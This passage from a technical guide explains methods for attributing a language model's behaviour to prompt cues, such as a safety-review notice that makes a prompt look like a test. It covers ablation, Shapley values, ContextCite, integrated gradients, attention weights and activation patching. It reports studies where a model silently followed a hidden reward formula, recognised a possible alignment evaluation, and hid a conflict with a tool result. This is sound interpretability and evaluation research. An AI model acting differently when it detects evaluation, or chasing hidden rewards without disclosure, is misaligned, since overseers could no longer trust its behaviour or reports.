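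However, the average doesn't distinguish redundant cues from independent ones. Two independent cues that each add 1.25 would get the same scores as the redundant pair, but removing one of them would cut refusals from 88% to 68%, while removing one of the redundant pair cuts them only to 87%. An operator deciding whether to delete the notice would want to know which case applies. The auditor can tell by scoring each cue twice, once by deleting it from the full prompt and once by adding it to a prompt stripped of all suspected cues. Here the notice scores 0.1 when deleted and 2.4 when added, and the gap indicates redundancy. The pattern reverses for cues that work only together, such as an opinion that sways the model only when a pharmacist holds it. Deleting one of these cues has a large effect, while adding it alone has a small one.

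A test prompt tends to look like a test in several ways at once, so its cues are likely to be redundant. The auditor should group spans by what they suggest and remove each group as a whole. If that changes the behaviour, the auditor can test smaller groups to find which combinations are sufficient.

A span can also repeat information already in the model's weights. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned three open models on a cybersecurity corpus and compared how four attribution methods ranked the same six passages before and after. Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Two unrelated rankings of six passages would score about 0.33, so some of the disagreement may be noise in the methods. Scores from the three methods based on the reply's probability also shifted down after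 fine-tuning.

Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should get credit even if the model already learned its content in training. That makes sense when choosing citations, but in a cue audit the low score is correct, because removing the passage would not change what this model does. If the pharmacist's model learned in training that the combination is safe, the opinion and the web page should both score near zero. But the auditor can't infer from this that the web page would be harmless to a model with different training.

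### Random ablations and a linear fit

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, proposed a method that removes many spans at a time. It cuts the context into $d$ spans, usually sentences, and makes random versions of the prompt in which each span has an even chance of staying. For each version it records how probable the original reply $R$ would have been. If $v$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which spans stay, the quantity is

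$$g(v) = \mathrm{logit}\, p(R \mid v)$$

The method then fits a linear surrogate, a simple formula that predicts the model's behaviour from the list:

$$\hat{g}(v) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of span $i$. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the weights can be fitted even when there are more spans than runs. In an example about Antarctic weather, 32 ablations of a 98-sentence context were enough to identify two sentences that explained most of the reply. Removing both had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear formula suited this case well.

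With all four versions of the invented prompt and no penalty, the fit gives the notice and the formatting 1.25 each. It predicts log-odds of about 2.58 with both cues, 1.33 with one and 0.08 with neither, and each prediction is off by 0.575. Consistent errors like these suggest that the cues interact, so it is useful to check predictions against fresh ablations.

Random ablation works less well when a cue has many substitutes. If any one of ten cues is enough to cause a refusal, the notice makes a difference only when the other nine are missing, which happens in one of every 512 random versions. A run of 32 or even 256 ablations will probably contain no such case, and all ten cues will score near zero. The Shapley value would give each cue a tenth of the effect, because it gives small subsets as much total weight as medium-sized ones. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution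 in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a milder case, in which three AI agents all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Single deletion gives each agent 0, the Shapley value gives each about 4.7, and ContextCite's kind of averaging would give each 3.5.

The LASSO penalty creates a related problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose it because a few sentences usually account for a statement in a summary or an answer, and their measurements support this for those tasks. But a prompt can look like a test because of many small details that each matter little, and the penalty may set all their weights to zero. An auditor who suspects this can use larger spans, or weaken the penalty and run more ablations.

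### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when the input changes very slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every token, far more cheaply than deleting tokens one by one. Unfortunately, a gradient taken at the full prompt can be close to zero for a cue that matters. Suppose the presence of the notice, $a$, and of the formatting, $b$, can each vary smoothly from 0 to 1, with the log-odds of refusal given by

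$$f(a,b) = -0.5 + 2.4a + 2.4b - 2.3ab$$

This formula reproduces all four values in the invented example. With both cues fully present, the gradient for the notice is 2.4 − 2.3 = 0.1, so the gradient misses the redundancy, just as single deletion does.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$. As Bau Lab gives it, the score for input $i$ is

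$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, $a$ and $b$ both equal $\alpha$ along a straight path from neither cue to both. The notice's gradient falls steadily from 2.4 to 0.1, averaging 1.25. The scores always add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the real input, which is 2.5 here. This property is called completeness.

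Completeness does not determine how the total is divided. If the path adds all of the notice before any of the formatting, the notice gets 2.4 and the formatting 0.1. The straight path treats the two equally, which is a sensible convention that the model's behaviour does not require. In a language model, the path runs between vectors that represent tokens, and most points between two such vectors do not correspond to any word. Nguyen cites two methods that use other paths, discretized and sequential integrated gradients, and notes that changing the path changed the scores.

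The baseline matters at least as much. Common choices include vectors of zeros, padding tokens, an average token vector and random text. These compare the prompt with something no user would send, so they are poorly suited to measuring the effect of one notice. An auditor can instead use the same prompt with the notice replaced by a filler sentence of the same token length. Since $x_i - x'_i$ is zero wherever the two prompts agree, all the credit goes to the words of the notice. The scores divide the difference in the model's output among those words, which could suggest whether "safety", "researchers" or "review" is worth testing separately.

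Bau Lab estimates that the method takes roughly 50 to 300 passes per output, and the auditor needs access to the model's weights. The lab's notes also describe a check from Adebayo and colleagues (2018) that takes little compute. The auditor recalculates the scores on a copy of the model with random weights. If the pattern of scores looks much the same, it reflects the method or the text rather than what the model learned. Integrated gradients passed this check, while guided backpropagation, a popular alternative for images, failed it.

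### Measuring whether scores predict ablations

Researchers usually evaluate attribution scores with two measures based on removing spans. The top-k drop is the fall in the reply's log-probability when the $k$ highest-scoring spans are removed:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k)$$

Here $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ the reply. A method that finds more influential spans gets a larger drop. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, covers all the spans. The researcher makes $m$ random ablations, predicts the effect of each by adding up the scores of the spans that stay, and compares the predicted order with the real one:

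$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(v^{(j)})\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_i \tau_i v_i^{(j)}\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the score of span $i$, and $f(v^{(j)})$ is the reply's probability under ablation $j$. $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical.

On these measures, ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or outperformed averaged attention weights, gradient size and text similarity in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests on two models and three datasets. Trinh and colleagues later reported similar results, with an LDS for ContextCite between 0.87 and 0.97 on Llama-3-8B across three datasets, and between 0.77 and 0.90 on the larger Qwen3-32B.

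Scores can have a high LDS and still get effect sizes badly wrong, because LDS compares only orders. In the invented example, scoring each cue 0.1 puts the four versions of the prompt in the right order, with both cues first, one cue next and neither last. This gives a perfect LDS of 1, and so does scoring each cue 1.25. The top-1 drop also fails to detect the problem, since removing either cue alone changes little. Only the top-2 drop, from removing both cues, shows that they matter. An auditor should therefore check the drop for several values of $k$, and plot predicted against actual effects instead of relying on a correlation.

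These measures also favour methods that resemble them. Trinh and colleagues point out that the top-1 drop closely matches what leave-one-out calculates, while LDS matches what ContextCite fits. On Qwen3-8B, AttriBoT, a fast approximation to leave-one-out, had a top-1 drop of 99.8 on one question-answering set, compared with 61.7 for ContextCite, but ContextCite had a slightly higher LDS. This bias is acceptable when the auditor wants to know what removing part of the prompt would do, but not when the scores are used to decide which method best describes how the model works.

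### Learning which heads' attention to trust

The model already computes attention weights, so using them as scores would take almost no extra compute if they could predict the effects of ablation. Researchers have long disputed whether attention explains a model's output. The simplest method, averaging the weights over all heads, has a mixed record. In the ContextCite tests, it performed almost as well as the surrogate on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model.

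Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, suspected that averaging mixes useful heads with useless ones. Their example is a football report and the question of how long a kicker's shortest field goal was. One head in Phi-3.5-mini attends to the three distances that appear in the answer, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words. Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient. For a span $s$ and a reply $Y$, it first adds up the attention a head pays to the span's tokens and averages over the reply's tokens:

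$$A_{\ell h}(s) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{j \in Y}\sum_{i \in s} a^{\ell h}_{ji}$$

Here $a^{\ell h}_{ji}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives token $i$ when the model generates token $j$. The span's score is a weighted sum over all heads:

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ start out equal, which reproduces the plain average. Training then adjusts them so that, across random ablations, the summed scores of the spans left in the prompt correlate as strongly as possible with the log-odds of the original reply. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 training examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 forward passes. Once the coefficients are trained, scoring a new reply requires no ablations and takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights.

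The researchers tested AT2 with top-5 drop and LDS, using 400 examples from each dataset. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news and answered questions from supplied text. For a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the researchers attributed replies to its written thoughts as well as its prompt. AT2 did better than averaged attention and a gradient method throughout. It roughly matched a ContextCite-style surrogate that used many ablations for every reply, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients trained on a general instruction dataset worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

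Attention weights contain information about which spans matter, but learning how to interpret them requires ablations. These results cover summaries, questions and opinion surveys, but a review notice that makes a reply more cautious may act through heads that contribute little when a model copies a number from a football report. To account for this, an auditor can include prompts with known cues in the training set and check the scores against ablations on other prompts.

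Cohen-Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that AT2 captures only first-order effects, so it cannot represent the redundancy between a notice and formatting. Attention also contributes to the model's predictions for all possible next tokens, not just the one it picks. If "cat" and "dog" are about equally likely next words, the model attends to evidence for both, and AT2 may credit the evidence for "dog" when the model wrote "cat". Because training maximises a correlation, which ignores scale, the scores rank spans but don't estimate how much each one changes the log-odds. A large coefficient shows that a head's attention is a useful predictor, but not that the head carries the cue's influence.

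The comparison is less clear-cut for conversations between users and AI agents. *Tokengeist* (2026) tested how well attribution methods recover known links between parts of these conversations. On one benchmark, ContextCite did better than an attention-based method with two of four models, by 55.3 to 52.3 and by 54.0 to 50.0. ContextCite needed 64 forward passes per call, while the attention-based method needed a single call. An auditor with many long conversations could reasonably screen them with attention first and use ContextCite's ablations only for the replies that matter.

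### Irrelevant text in long prompts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested seven attribution methods on prompts where the relevant part is known. They used a hidden-sentence test like the one for retrieval heads. The model had to find a password in a long essay on other subjects. For correct answers, they measured the hit ratio, the share of credit that went to the system prompt, the hidden sentence or the question. They counted everything else as irrelevant.

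Most of the credit went to irrelevant text, and that share grew as prompts got longer. AT2 had the highest hit ratio of the existing methods in most settings, but on Mistral-7B its hit ratio fell from 20.4% in prompts of 1,000 tokens to 5.6% at 10,000. The hit ratio for gradient size fell from 10.2% to 1.2%. Much of the misplaced credit went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

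The decline looks less dramatic next to a method that gives every token equal credit, whose hit ratio also falls as irrelevant text accumulates, from 7.2% to 0.7%. AT2's hit ratio was about 2.8 times as high as that method's in the short prompts and 7.8 times as high in the long ones. A low hit ratio can reflect a bad ranking, but it can also occur when the hidden sentence has the highest individual scores, because thousands of tiny scores elsewhere can add up to most of the total.

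A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts, suggests that the rankings remain useful. With 90% of the tokens gone, Qwen3-14B still answered 56.0% of questions correctly when AT2 chose which tokens to remove, against 3.6% for the equal-credit baseline. For an auditor, the top few spans are therefore worth following up, but a statement such as "80% of the influence came from the web page" means little in a long prompt. The seven methods did not include ContextCite, so the result does not show how its scores would behave.

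Zhang and colleagues propose their own method, attention bias optimization (ABO), which adds an adjustable bonus $\alpha_i$ to the attention scores of each token $i$ in every head and layer. It then searches for the bonuses that minimise

$$L(\alpha) = -\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

The first term rewards a high probability of the target token $y$. The second penalises bonuses so that few tokens get a large one, using the function $\sigma$, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. ABO's hit ratio on Mistral-7B was 45.3% at 1,000 tokens and 15.4% at 10,000, well above those of the other methods.

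Part of that lead may come from the penalty, since this measure favours methods that concentrate credit on few tokens. ABO also finds tokens that would make the output more likely if the model attended to them more. This is a form of steering, so a sentence the model had ignored could score highly. In one experiment, a prompt contained three conflicting passwords and the model favoured the first. Extra attention to the second raised its probability from about 14% to 40% and changed the answer. An auditor trying to explain the original answer would not want to credit the second password. Zhang and colleagues add that the search can give different results on different runs and takes a lot of computation on a large scale.

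Because common words can receive credit, a simple precaution is to also score a matched prompt without the cue. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) supports this with results from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The paper's method traces credit from an answer back through the model's components to the input tokens in one run, with the attention weights held at their recorded values. Components in the first layer received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the task under study. Components in layers 2 to 6 that earlier experiments had tied to the task appeared in the traces 30 to 70 percentage points less often on matched prompts without it. If a comma or an attention head gets the same credit when filler replaces the notice, that credit is unrelated to the notice.

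### Choosing a method

The choice of scoring method depends first on how much access the auditor has to the model. Some commercial services return only text, so the auditor has to estimate each probability from repeated samples, and every ablation takes more model calls. An auditor who has the model's weights can use attention or gradients to pick out candidate spans, then confirm the highest-scoring ones by removing them, alone and in groups.

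| Method | Access needed | Cost for one reply | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one span at a time | Probability of a given reply, or graded samples | One run per span, plus one | Gives redundant cues scores near zero |
| Single-deletion estimates from derivatives (Liaw and colleagues) | Weights and gradients | Number of evaluations independent of prompt length | Same blindness to redundancy; depends on the stability assumption |
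| Shapley value | As for single deletion | Two runs for each sampled comparison; exact calculation doubles with every added span | Cannot distinguish redundant cues from independent ones |
| ContextCite | As for single deletion | 32 to 256 runs | Misses cues with many substitutes and effects spread over many small details |
| Integrated gradients | Weights and gradients | About 50 to 300 passes | Scores change with the baseline and the path |
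| Averaged attention | Attention weights | Almost nothing | Works on some models and fails on others |
| AT2 | Attention weights, and ablations for training | Less than one run, after about 64,000 for training | Ignores interactions; spreads credit over irrelevant text in long prompts |
| ABO | Ability to change attention scores | A separate search for each target token | Can credit text that the model originally ignored |

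## Reading attention weights and testing heads

An auditor who knows that the review notice changes the model's warnings may next ask which attention heads carry this effect. Many auditors start with a heat map of the attention weights, because software that runs open models can usually save them.

### What a heat map shows

A heat map shows one head's attention weights on one prompt. Each row represents a position the model is processing, and each column represents a position it can read from. Darker cells mean larger weights, and the weights in each row sum to 1. The model predicts each token at the position before it, so to see where the head attended when the model wrote "safe", the auditor looks at the row for the token just before "safe".

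A dark cell in the notice's columns shows that this head gave the notice a large weight on this prompt. Whether that affected the reply depends on what the head copied from the notice, where the head attends by default, and what the notice's positions contained when the head read them.

### Weight is not contribution

In the earlier worked example, a head gave the notice a weight of 0.67 and the pharmacist's opinion a weight of 0.24. Suppose that copying the notice's value vector at full weight would raise the log-odds of "safe" by 0.1, and copying the opinion's would raise them by 3. Multiplying each effect by its unrounded weight gives contributions of about 0.07 and 0.73. The notice would look almost three times as important as the opinion on a heat map of the weights, although the opinion contributed about eleven times as much to the log-odds.

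Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. They tested this on BERT, an early Google language model whose heads give large weights to punctuation and to the special tokens that separate passages. The vectors copied from those tokens were short. Weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69 for separator tokens, so the two largely cancelled out, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words.

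Length still ignores direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore multiply three quantities:

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $\tilde v_j = W_O v_j$ is what the head would output if it attended only to position $j$, and $o_i$ is the combined output of all heads in the layer. The contributions add up to 1 across heads and positions. A negative contribution means that the token opposed the layer's output.

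Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared contribution weights with raw attention weights in four open models. They ranked tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Raw weights gave the worst ranking and contribution weights the best, and adding direction brought the largest improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution among tokens after the first, while attention weight multiplied by alignment explained 83%.

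A copied vector's share of a layer's output does not measure its effect on the answer, because most of that output may concern grammar or topic while a small remainder determines whether the model warns the pharmacist. An auditor can replace $o_i$ with the direction that raises "safe" relative to "dangerous" at the end of the model, and calculate how far each copied vector points that way. This misses any effect that passes through later layers, so a contribution near zero does not rule out that the head affects the answer.

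### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it has to attend somewhere even when no token is relevant. In trained models, that is often the first token, usually a marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers call such positions attention sinks. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B went to that marker. The paper also describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the beginning marker otherwise. The marker had the shortest value vector, so attending to it left the residual stream almost unchanged.

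The first token's key vectors are also short, which should lower its attention scores. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) attributes the token's high scores to its key pointing in nearly the same direction as the queries, whatever those queries encode. A large weight on a sink is therefore weak evidence of what the head's query encodes.

Sinks can extend beyond the first token. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured attention in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages from novels. Oskin counted as sinks the beginning marker, the first 64 positions, line breaks, and any token that took over 5% of a passage's attention. Together they received 60% of all attention, and 84% in layer 2. An operator's review notice in a system prompt may well fall within the first 64 positions and could get a large weight just for being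 early, so the auditor should check whether a filler sentence in the same place gets as much.

Hiding the sink's column and rescaling the rest can make an almost idle head appear to specialise in review notices. For example, if a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the beginning marker, 0.06 to the notice and 0.04 to everything else, the rescaled map gives the notice 0.60.

Deleting the beginning marker from the prompt is worse, because the model depends on it. When Barbero and colleagues removed it from Gemma 7B's prompts, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed the vectors at other positions much more than it did with the marker present. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B point slightly against those of other tokens. Shrinking the first token's value vectors towards zero steadily worsened the model's predictions. They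 infer that the sink cancels the accumulated effect of many small, irrelevant weights.

The model's design also affects how much attention goes to sinks. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that a small model trained with a dedicated sink token concentrated its attention on that token across layers and heads. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a gate that can scale down a head's output cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a gated model, the auditor has to include the gate when calculating contributions, since a head can attend strongly to the notice while its gate suppresses what the head copied.

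Some layers have no softmax attention weights to plot. In Kimi K3, 69 of 93 layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running memory instead of computing a softmax over positions (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*). A heat map of the model's softmax attention therefore leaves out about three quarters of its layers, any of which could carry the notice's influence.

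### Information that has moved to another token

As in the Zambia example, a position may hold information that earlier layers copied from other tokens, which the heat map's labels do not show. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, traced such copying in GPT-2 small, using invented film reviews that ended "This movie is". Some heads copied the sentiment of the review's adjective and verb to the word "movie" in that ending. Later heads read the sentiment from there as well as from the original words.

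The same researchers tested a model on classifying the sentiment of real film reviews. Removing the sentiment direction from the activations at every position eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%. An auditor who dismissed attention to commas as noise would have missed much of the sentiment information the model used.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment, on a cue about reward. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the original vector accurately.

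The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing a formula, inside a pair of tags, that rewards even numbers. The user then asked for a random odd integer between 0 and 100. The model always gave an odd number without the system prompt, but with it almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Increasing the reward made even answers more frequent.

The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned that even numbers earned a reward, that this might be an alignment evaluation, and that both odd and even answers were possible. The angle bracket token at the end of the closing tag encoded the reward especially strongly.

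To test whether the information at that bracket affected the answer, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in its description. They converted the original and edited descriptions into vectors and subtracted one from the other. They averaged this difference over five descriptions, added a multiple of the average to the model's activations at the bracket alone, and sampled an answer. They repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions.

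The edit produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. This comparison makes it less likely that any disturbance at the bracket would have had the same effect. The edit also concerned reward and penalty, so it probably didn't work by promoting odd numbers directly.

An auditor who examined only attention to "reward" or to the formula could have overlooked this route, because later heads can get information about the reward from a punctuation mark. The experiment does not show which heads did so, or that the bracket was the only place holding the information. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt and the numerical computation, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The result is a reason to check punctuation, but it does not show how often information about cues moves there.

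How much information models move to punctuation tokens seems to vary a lot. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained three models on short logic puzzles and set activations to zero at chosen tokens, one layer at a time. They counted full stops and question marks as necessary if removing them ruined the answers, and as sufficient if keeping only them preserved the answers. Punctuation met both tests in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of 24 in a DeepSeek model, and none in Gemma. Even the GPT-2 figure may overstate relocation, because the example puzzles end with a question mark, where the model probably forms its answer anyway.

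Chauhan and colleagues also took two puzzles, swapped the activations at their first full stops, and then asked the model about the fact that came before the full stop in the other puzzle. In the DeepSeek model, a swap at layer 4 transferred the fact in about 60% of cases, compared with about 20% at other layers. In Gemma such swaps had almost no effect.

A model can also store results it has computed at the positions of earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Further analysis indicated that it had worked out the answer while reading the question and later attended more strongly to that stored answer than to the tool's result. A heat map would show attention to the question, but not that those positions already contained an answer.

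### The 2019 dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied recurrent networks with one attention layer, an older design than the transformer. On tasks such as classifying reviews, attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words. Jain and Wallace also found that very different weights could leave a prediction almost unchanged. They argued that a set of weights cannot be the reason for a prediction if a contradictory set produces the same result.

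Later that year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each example while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The weights and the rest of the network had been trained together, so the altered weights might not occur in any trained network. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to match the original predictions with different attention weights. When they gave each set of weights to a simpler model, it performed better with the original weights. They also argued that finding a second explanation for a prediction does not refute the first.

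Jain and Wallace could change the weights so freely partly because moving attention between two positions with nearly the same value vector barely changes the output. Later work on transformers supports their doubts about raw weights, which came last in Cunningham and Muça Cirone's removal tests. But the AT2 results showed that weights contain usable information once ablations have established how much to trust each head. An auditor can test what a particular head does, so the general question of whether attention is explanation has become less important for auditing.

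### Ablating a head

To ablate a head, the auditor replaces its output and measures the behaviour again. Tigges and colleagues describe two common replacements, zeros and the head's average output over a dataset. Zeros can mislead if the head normally adds a roughly constant vector that later layers rely on, because removing it may damage the model for reasons unrelated to the cue. An average over equal numbers of prompts with and without the notice keeps that vector and removes the difference in the head's output between the two kinds of prompt.

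The auditor has to ablate the head on both versions of the prompt, because the question is whether the notice's effect shrinks. Here are invented log-odds that the model will warn the pharmacist:

| | With notice | Without notice | Effect of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Head A ablated | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.60 |
| Head B ablated | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Ablating head A makes warnings much less likely with or without the notice, so the notice's effect stays the same. Head A may help the model recognise questions about drugs. An auditor who tested only prompts with the notice might wrongly conclude that head A carries the notice's influence. Ablating head B removes nearly all of the notice's effect and doesn't change the model's behaviour on prompts without the notice.

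Even head B's result doesn't prove that it attends to the notice. The head may pick up information about the notice from a full stop, or supply something else the model needs before the notice can have an effect. If ablation changes nothing, the head may be irrelevant, or other heads may do the same job. Ablating random heads from the same layer shows how much the effect varies when any head is removed.

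### Blocking attention from one position to another

Attention blocking is narrower than head ablation. The auditor stops one position from copying information from another, in one or more heads, and leaves those heads' other connections in place. If the notice has less effect when the position where the answer forms can't copy from it, the model was using information copied directly from the notice.

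The auditor can apply the block before or after the softmax. Setting the notice's score to minus infinity before the softmax shifts the head's attention to the other positions. In the example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the opinion's weight would rise from 0.24 to 0.73, and its contribution to the log-odds would rise from 0.73 to 2.19. The auditor might then credit the notice with a change that came from extra attention to the opinion. Setting the notice's weight to zero after the softmax avoids this, but the notice still reduces the attention on other positions, so that part of its influence remains.

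He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, blocked attention after the softmax to study how the open model Qwen3-8B repeats a name from its prompt. They put 100 names into five templates, such as a sentence about a visitor signing a register, and blocked attention to the name in eight neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention in the first half of the model had little effect. Blocking it in two separate groups of layers in the second half caused the most failures.

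They then let the final position attend to the name but stopped the words in between from doing so. In almost half of cases the model gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two templates it often gave a wrong name or none, and the final position attended less to the name than before. When He and colleagues restored that attention to its original level, nearly all the answers again identified the right person.

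In these prompts, though, the intermediate words mostly affected how later positions attended to the name, rather than simply storing it. When the final position could attend only to those words, almost every answer was wrong. Adding a closely related description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", sometimes let the model recover the name, but "a human" hardly helped. So if blocking a route changes the answer, the route may have carried the cue's content or influenced where a later head attended.

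If blocking the direct route has no effect, the information may have travelled through another token. The auditor can widen the block so that no later position can attend to the notice. In a standard transformer, applying this block before the softmax in every head and layer must remove all influence of the notice's content. If swapping the notice for filler of the same length still changes the model's output, the code has a mistake. The auditor can then unblock groups of positions and layers to find which ones restore the effect.

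### Patching activations and paths

For activation patching, the auditor runs two prompts of the same length, one with the notice and one with filler. The auditor then reruns the filler prompt, replaces one activation with the recorded one from the notice prompt, and measures how much of the difference in behaviour appears:

$$R = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{filler}}}{g_{\text{notice}} - g_{\text{filler}}}$$

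If the log-odds of a warning are 0.8 with the notice, 0.2 with filler and 0.5 after the patch, $R$ is 0.5, so the patched activation was enough to produce half of the effect. The auditor can also patch an activation from the filler run into the notice run to see how much of the effect disappears. The two results can differ. If either of two heads can produce the whole effect alone, patching one into the filler run will reproduce all of it, but replacing one in the notice run will remove none of it.

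$R$ becomes unstable when the notice's effect is small, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies noise. The auditor may want to use only the prompt pairs with the largest effects, but should choose them with one set of samples and calculate $R$ with another. Otherwise some pairs will qualify by chance, and the estimate of the original effect will be too high.

Patching the whole residual stream at each position and layer can show where information has moved. In early layers, patching should reproduce the notice's effect only at the notice's own tokens. If patching a later full stop starts to reproduce the effect at layer 12, some head has moved information there by that layer. The auditor can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the vector alone. Tigges and colleagues patched a sentiment direction in the open model Pythia-1.4B and reversed the predicted sentiment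 of 53.5% of real review phrases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction.

A failed patch at one layer is weak evidence that a model does not use the patched information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose second line normally ended in "rabbit". They replaced the activation at the line break with one rebuilt from a description about a mouse, and the rhyme did not change. The same procedure reliably produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the model's planning. In Opus, adding the difference between the two descriptions instead of replacing the activation worked about half the time.

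Patching a head's output changes the input of every later component, while path patching tests a single connection. Suppose head 1 copies something from the notice to a full stop, and head 2 attends to that full stop from the position where the answer forms. The auditor reruns the filler prompt with head 1's output from the notice prompt, holds all other heads at their outputs recorded on the filler prompt, and records the input that would reach head 2. The auditor then runs the filler prompt again, gives head 2 that input, and lets everything after it run normally.

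If the warnings become more likely, head 1 influences the answer through head 2. If nothing changes, the influence may pass through a third head, which the auditor was holding fixed, or bypass head 2 entirely. The auditor can also patch only head 2's query, key or value input to help distinguish a change in where head 2 attends from a change in what it copies. Tigges and colleagues alternated between path patching and inspecting attention patterns to find the nine heads in GPT-2 small that handled the film reviews.

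### Heads that compensate for one another

When one head is removed, another can compensate for it. Kamath and colleagues saw signs of this in Claude Haiku 3.5 when it completed a text about "Aunt Sally" by repeating her name. They weakened a feature for the names of aunts and uncles, but only in its effect on where certain heads attended. They had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of the heads to make the model suggest common aunts' names instead of "Sally".

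Kamath and colleagues needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to change the behaviour when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, so that those heads attended exactly as in the original run. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a later head starts. Many alterations would also be needed if the behaviour were spread evenly over many heads, but that alone would not explain why freezing the others reduced the number so much. The result comes from a footnote about one kind of behaviour, so the reduction may be larger or smaller for other cues.

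An auditor should report ablation results with and without freezing the other heads' attention patterns, because they measure different things. Suppose ablating a head lowers the notice's effect from 0.60 to 0.55 when the other heads can respond, and to 0.25 when their patterns are frozen. The drop to 0.55 predicts what would happen if a developer removed the head. The drop to 0.25 is a better estimate of what the head contributed in the original run, though still an imperfect one, because heads with frozen patterns can copy different information from the same positions and MLP layers can also respond.

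Testing heads in pairs would catch some compensation, but a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs. It takes less compute to rank heads by patching, ablate a large group from the top of the ranking, and check that the notice's effect disappears. The auditor can then restore heads a few at a time to see which ones bring the effect back.

### Checks before accepting "this head reads the cue"

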